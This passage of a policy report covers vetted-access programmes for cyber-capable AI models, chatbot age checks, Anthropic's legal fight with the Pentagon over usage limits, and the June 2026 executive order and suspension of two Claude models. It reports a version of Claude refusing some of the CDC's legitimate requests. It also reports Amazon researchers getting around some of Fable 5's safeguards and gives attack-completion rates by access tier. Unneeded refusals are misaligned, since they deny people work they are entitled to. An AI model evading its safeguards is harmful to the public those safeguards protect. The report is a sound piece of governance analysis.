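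Companies also look for signs of a professional record. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved three hours later. Its impression was that early approvals favoured people with published work and a link to a particular organisation. If that is right, self-taught researchers would be at a disadvantage.

### The cloud-customer rule

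In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The idea came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

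The draft would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to make their foreign resellers run similar checks. Supporters saw a gap in the export controls on advanced chips, since a foreign company that could not buy the chips could rent them in an American data centre.

Privacy advocates objected that the rule would end anonymous hosting, which some dissidents and whistleblowers depend on. The rule would also have affected Americans, because a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

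The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the reports on AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place. The privacy advocates and the cloud companies had wanted to stop or narrow the draft, but the change of president explains the delay at least as well as their comments do. California's version of the customer check had already failed with SB 1047.

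### Age checks for chatbots

Civil society groups were much more divided over age checks. Several parents had sued chatbot companies after their teenage children died by suicide, and child-safety groups wanted companies to find out which users were minors. Digital rights groups replied that companies can't identify minors without checking adults too.

In October 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would bar minors from AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship or romance) and require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Bereaved parents and child-safety groups supported the bill. EFF opposed it, arguing that adults would have to submit identity documents or facial scans to use an ordinary chatbot, and that teenagers would lose useful tools.

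In California, Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the product could not foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Governor Newsom vetoed it that autumn, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. He signed SB 243, which requires companies to take extra precautions with users they know to be minors but does not require them to check anyone's age. He also signed AB 1043. From 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer will state the user's age, without having to show a document, and the operating system will send apps the user's age bracket.

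California's wording on identity checks was therefore closer to what digital rights groups wanted, though child-safety groups won some of the protections they had asked for. The veto of AB 1064 is weak evidence of digital rights groups' influence, because technology companies had also lobbied against the bill.

Companies went further than California law required. Character.AI, a popular companion service, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating the age of users of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, from signals such as account use. Adults whom the software wrongly treats as minors can prove their age through Persona. OpenAI had acknowledged that asking for ID compromised adults' privacy but considered it worthwhile. Also in January, the company joined Common Sense Media, a leading child-safety group, in supporting a California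 ballot proposal that included age estimation.

With age estimation, most adults don't have to show an identity document, but even a small error rate affects many people. If the software misclassified 2% of 100 million adults as minors, two million would have to prove their age or accept a restricted service.

A company that is unsure of a user's age can offer them a safer version of its chatbot, but cybersecurity programmes turn minors away. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, so a 17-year-old who has found and reported serious security flaws cannot join.

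### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company had trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and used software to flag suspicious activity, but these safeguards also interrupted legitimate security work. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process to reduce these interruptions. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

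In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, the top one with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that individuals applied online and companies applied through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

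The first 17 members that OpenAI named, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were eight banks or other financial firms, such as Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and nine technology and security companies. The first four grant recipients, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, are also companies, though OpenAI chose them partly for work that protects open-source software. Government institutes in the United States and Britain received GPT-5.4-Cyber to test it.

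By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for approved defenders, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that conversations with security leaders in federal and state government and at major companies informed the approach, but it mentions no civil liberties or consumer group.

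In August OpenAI introduced the Daybreak Blue and Red tiers, which differ widely in how much of the riskiest work they allow. OpenAI tested its models on requests that involved chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. OpenAI designed Blue for other tasks, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, so the 2% does not measure its usefulness for those. But individuals normally cannot apply for Red, and an independent researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable gains almost nothing from Blue.

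Individual members have also had to meet stricter security conditions since October. They need a paid plan and a certified physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone does not count. These conditions are sensible, because a thief who took over an approved account would also get the permissive model, but they add a purchase and some technical work for unpaid volunteers.

Mistakes have been hard to correct. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Persona had accepted his ID but OpenAI had still turned him down, although Anthropic had approved him at once. A teammate got in after several attempts on different devices. In August OpenAI removed some members' access because of its own technical error, apologised, and told them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. One of them wrote in *Daybreak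 Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that he had been approved for more than a month but was now ineligible, and that support staff could not restore the earlier result. These are users' own accounts and cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic initially gave access to a small group of selected organisations so they could find flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had a comparable tool.

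Anthropic named ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as outside launch partners, along with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Some were non-profits that maintain widely used code. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

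Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring organisations with that reach is a defensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because repairing one flaw in a common program protects everyone who runs it. But a town's water utility would rarely qualify on its own. The town would benefit if the utility's software supplier were a member, unless the weakness lay in how the utility had connected its own systems.

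According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing's members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic thinks the full number is at least five times higher. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing vulnerabilities was now the bottleneck, so a volunteer who maintains a program may need help with repairs more than a model that finds more flaws.

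### Who asked for wider access

Many organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes to join Glasswing, Axios reported in June in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Hospital executives also hoped to take part, according to *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anthropic said it had planned the June expansion after working with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

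Hospitals had conflicting interests. Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which health organisations share warnings about cyberattacks, worried about what would happen if Mythos spread too soon. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports that the group compared Mythos with Cobalt Strike, an attack-simulation program that criminals had abused since 2012. Microsoft, Health-ISAC and the software's owner made real progress against the abuse only in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because criminals can run illicit copies of Cobalt Strike on their own machines, whereas Anthropic keeps Mythos on servers it controls or supervises and can cut users off. Cobalt Strike still shows that a tool can reach other people even when its customers are vetted.

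In the best-documented outside request, Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to reconsider the confidentiality agreements that Glasswing members had signed. In May the company let members share their findings with outsiders. Anthropic said that partners had originally asked for confidentiality and that it had adapted the terms as the programme matured. The change could help a hospital outside the programme learn of a threat, but it did not let the hospital use the model.

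Among groups outside large companies, open-source maintainers gained the most. OpenAI gave selected maintainers conditional access to its security tools. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and in October the company began offering projects free, regular scans. Both companies had a strong interest in helping because their customers and products depend on open-source code. Anthropic consulted maintainers but did not identify a request of theirs that it then met, so their influence remains unproven under the four-step test.

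Small utilities mostly got indirect help. OpenAI's April action plan proposed to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security contractors and industry bodies, because few of them could run the models themselves. TechInformed pointed out that this shifts part of the risk to the contractors, whose remote-management tools attackers already exploit. In October, Anthropic (2026) started a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. OpenAI takes requests for subsidised access from infrastructure operators, non-profits and maintainers, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees neither money nor access to a model. In November, OpenAI also announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure.

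### Two companies as gatekeepers

The companies' security argument is that if defenders could use a model like Mythos first, they could repair the worst flaws before attackers found them. In June, Anthropic expected that many other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Opening applications to everyone on the first day would have given attackers a chance to get access while the company was still learning how to vet people.

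The main criticism, set out by Axios, is that security firms that used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure now also depend on whether two AI companies admit them to their vetted-user programmes. Firms that are admitted can sell better services than rivals still waiting. Restricting a model can also help an AI company sell it, by making the company look responsible and the model look valuable.

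OpenAI has only partly kept its promise of objective criteria. An automated ID check treats a famous researcher and an unknown one alike. But OpenAI also weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judgment and favours organisations that protect many others. Its approach was still more open than Anthropic's in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations.

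Some researchers also object that the checks mainly slow down honest people. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This objection is stronger if open models have nearly caught up with the restricted ones, because the restrictions then mainly affect people who follow the rules. If open models are far behind, the restrictions still deny attackers something important.

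### How entry works now

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme that had relaxed safeguards on its less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers, which now include Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days | No default limit for organisations |
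| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | None | 25 |

Applicants need a paid Claude plan or an account through a supported cloud service, and they apply in Anthropic's Verification Portal. Individuals go through Anthropic's usual ID check. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies for everyone. Applicants then describe their security work, confirm they have the required account protections and accept the terms. The 30-day data retention that began with Fable 5 also applies, although some organisations are exempt.

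The higher tiers require evidence that established firms are more likely to have. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also accepts smaller firms with neither, if they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. A new two-person firm would have to wait, but the requirements are public, so it can work out what it lacks.

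Anthropic has also published general grounds for refusal, including work outside the programme's defensive purpose, doubts about who the applicant is, and a risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to share them. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, according to an October version of the rules. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

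The new tiers made Mythos available to far more people. In April, open-source maintainers could apply for it through Anthropic's Claude for Open Source programme. Now independent security researchers can apply too, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. What members can do with a model depends on their tier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each. Without membership, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Most of the blocks under Defense Access were intended, because that tier is not meant for staging attacks, but it is the highest tier open to individuals.

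Biologists apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, because approval for security work does not relax the safeguards on biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $40 per million it writes. Since 30 November, verified US public-sector teams have also been able to use the model in a version of Amazon's cloud built for sensitive government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). That cloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by US arms-export rules.

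## Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance use, 2026

Vetted-user programmes mostly restrict private users, but in early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two restrictions on the US military's use of Claude. The military wanted no limits except those set by law.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms let the department use it for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits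 and could not see how the department used the model.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services.

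The clause would have left the limits to existing law and, in practice, to the government's reading of it. If an agency legally obtained millions of records about Americans, its analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person, possibly without breaking any law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better models might eventually be reliable enough, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

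On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying national defence, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

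The two sides still kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Zvi reproduces the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. Michael wanted one more change to a passage on bulk data collection, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". A lawyer could argue that the original wording requires a law authorising the collection, while Michael's requires only that no law forbid it.

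### What the label does

Two federal statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that could compromise its systems, and Hegseth used both. The government had never before applied the label under one of them, section 3252, to an American company.

| Measure | What it restricted | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | A California court ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation |
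| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | The same court found that it had no legal basis, which the government conceded |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | The same court struck it down |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | An appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

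The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Civilian agencies acted faster on the president's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

The section 4713 designation covers work that contractors do "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. An engineer who uses Claude to draft maintenance manuals for a navy ship would have to stop, even though the manuals have nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says it is unclear whether the ban also covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the contract. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic's products entirely, and employees who do no military work would lose access too.

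The measures also affected companies outside defence. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it was challenging designations under two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote, in the text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that the department could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which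 the First Amendment forbids. She also found that it had given the company no chance to respond and had probably misused a statute aimed at saboteurs.

Lin's final ruling on 27 August confirmed most of this after the government had produced its records. The Pentagon based its whole case for the designation on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The department's regulations required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government did not contest this evidence but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no basis for suspecting that it would.

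### The D.C. Circuit

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during the US war with Iran. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao both stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

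On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The decision depended largely on a difference between the statutes. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

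Worries about trained refusals have some practical basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But every major AI company trains its models to refuse some tasks, so the majority's definition of "manipulate" could cover all of these companies. National Law Review argues that it could even cover a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

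The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a contract dispute and found that Anthropic's speech had not caused the designation. The timing fits both explanations, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticised the government's demand and refused it. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority's view, since he had tied the designation to the contract clause. But a contract dispute does not explain why he told military contractors to end even their unrelated business with Anthropic, an order the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing.

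Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court on 13 October. The company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

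The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview and cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, news outlets had reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was beginning to use Mythos.

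### What outside groups told the judges

Many outsiders submitted friend-of-the-court briefs, which let people who are not parties to a case offer arguments or information. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the briefs filed in Washington, including those supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

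EFF filed jointly with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute, the First Amendment Lawyers Association and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. EFF also supported Anthropic in California. It argued that the sanctions were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF's June brief, *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cites two cases in which officials attacked speech by pressuring other businesses. In one, a state commission threatened book distributors, and in the other, a sheriff pushed credit card companies to drop a website. Hegseth's order put similar pressure on contractors.

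The ACLU and CDT filed their own brief in Washington, asking the court to suspend the designation (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026). On 8 April, the judges accepted the brief and refused the suspension in the same order.

Lin agreed with the civil liberties groups about retaliation, but there is little evidence that she relied on them. In March she wrote that numerous outside briefs had described harm to the public, including less open discussion of AI safety. In August she cited two briefs by name, one from trade associations and one from 38 people who work in AI, as evidence that the sanctions would discourage others from speaking. She did not cite EFF or the ACLU. EFF's brief and Lin's ruling both cite a 1996 Supreme Court decision on contractors' free speech, but she would probably have considered such a leading case anyway. Anthropic had also made the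 retaliation argument. The trade associations and AI workers could provide testimony about the effects on other people, which the company could not.

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument was about democratic control. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, and that such decisions belonged to the president and the American people. Michael added a practical complaint, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic's head of policy swore the company had never sought a role in approving operations and had offered contract language disclaiming any veto.

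The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, says it filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a supplier that becomes part of military systems cannot keep a private veto over lawful operations, because the people who set the terms of war should be those most accountable to the public.

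That is a serious objection to relying on companies to protect civil liberties. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another chief executive could use the same contractual power to impose a worse rule. Anthropic could also drop its remaining limits at any time, as it had already dropped most of the others. But the argument mainly supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that right, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The argument is a much weaker justification for stopping civilian agencies from using Claude. Congress could also settle the disagreement by writing limits on AI surveillance into law, which would then apply even under terms allowing "all lawful uses".

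Anthropic's rule to protect civil liberties limited what the state could do with Claude, and the state responded by restricting Anthropic's customers. Contractors lost Claude for ordinary military work even if they had no interest in the two prohibited uses. The public may have gained little protection. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the talks with Anthropic broke down. If the September ruling stands, other AI companies will have to consider whether they could lose their business with military contractors by keeping a similar limit.

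### Where the limits came from

The published record contains no sign that an outside group shaped either limit. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. In court, the company said that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its founding purpose. Campaigners had opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for years, and Anthropic's staff presumably knew their arguments, but that is not evidence that anyone asked Anthropic for these limits. The claim that civil society influenced the limits therefore fails at the first of the four steps.

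The civil liberties groups joined the dispute in March, after the government imposed its sanctions. They defended Anthropic's right to set limits and speak about them without punishment, which is different from helping decide what the limits should cover. Amodei and Michael had negotiated the wording on surveillance by private email, and the court record contains no evidence that they consulted anyone representing the people under surveillance.

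## The June 2026 executive order and the suspension of two Claude models

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court, other parts of the Trump administration were deciding whether the government should test powerful models before companies released them. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, had made the question urgent in April. By early May, the press was reporting that the White House planned some kind of screening.

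### Requests for mandatory testing

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the reported plan in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent to President Trump on 11 May, but asked for a stronger one. ARI wanted developers seeking federal contracts to have to submit their models for evaluation and get approval before releasing them. It also wanted Congress to create an enforcement office that could fine companies.

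The group proposed protections against abuse of this power. Independent researchers and academics would take part in the reviews, and the government would publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details. Officials from an agency in a legal or contract dispute with a company would not review that company's models. This rule would have applied to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

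Some Trump supporters wanted mandatory approval too. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute then published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters said the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the figure calls for some caution.

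### Who saw the drafts

AI companies were much more involved in the drafting. Officials briefed the leading developers, and on 19 May the White House sent a draft to private-sector representatives, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the draft, the government would ask developers to let it examine their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, though they could decline. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Anthropic later said it had worked on the approach since about late April with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. Press accounts mention no rights or consumer group among those who saw the text. The White House did not have to show it to anyone, because notice-and-comment requirements do not apply to executive orders.

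Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that since the previous evening Trump had spoken with Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and his own former AI adviser, David Sacks. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

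Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the preview from 90 days to 30. The law firm Pillsbury noted that officials had reportedly edited the text in response to industry concerns. The evidence of influence is much better for three powerful men than for ARI or Humans First, because the president stopped the order within hours of the men's objections and the new version was less demanding of companies. However, one of Axios' sources said that Trump simply hated regulation, so he may not have needed much persuading.

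| Subject | ARI's letter, 11 May | Executive order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers with at least $100 million a year in frontier computing costs or $500 million in AI revenue | Models above a classified threshold |
| Participation | Condition for federal contracts | Voluntary |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | Cyberattacks |
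| Test methods | Public, with exceptions | Classified |
| Agency in dispute with the developer | Its officials step aside | No rule |

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

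Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government can therefore help decide which companies use a model early, as well as test it. A company left out has no way to appeal, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

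Another provision could widen access by directing the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Vetted-user programmes had mostly reached such organisations indirectly. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how agencies will pay for the help.

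The order does not mention open weights. Its preview is designed for developers that first share a model with selected partners, which makes little sense for one that plans to release the weights to everyone at once. Such a developer could volunteer for testing or ignore the scheme. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

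Section 3, which sets up the preview, also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. This gave limited reassurance to companies worried about a licensing system, because the statement covers only that section and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension, 12 June to 1 July

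Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

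Sacks and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He also said the fault could have helped someone make a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

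The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models while it was testing them.

The Cato Institute (2026) objected the next day that the public had learned of the order only from Anthropic. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Transformer concluded in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials wanted to stop Americans from using the model too, and chose export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down completely. The official's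 remark fits that reading, since attackers inside the United States could also threaten government systems.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and institutions. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that many belonged to Project Glasswing. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model without a licence. Everyone else, including Americans outside these organizations, still had to wait for both models. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable, which Anthropic had built for the public.

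Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. On 30 June the company said it was still coordinating with the government on giving its other partners wider access to Mythos, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

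### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was also affected. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

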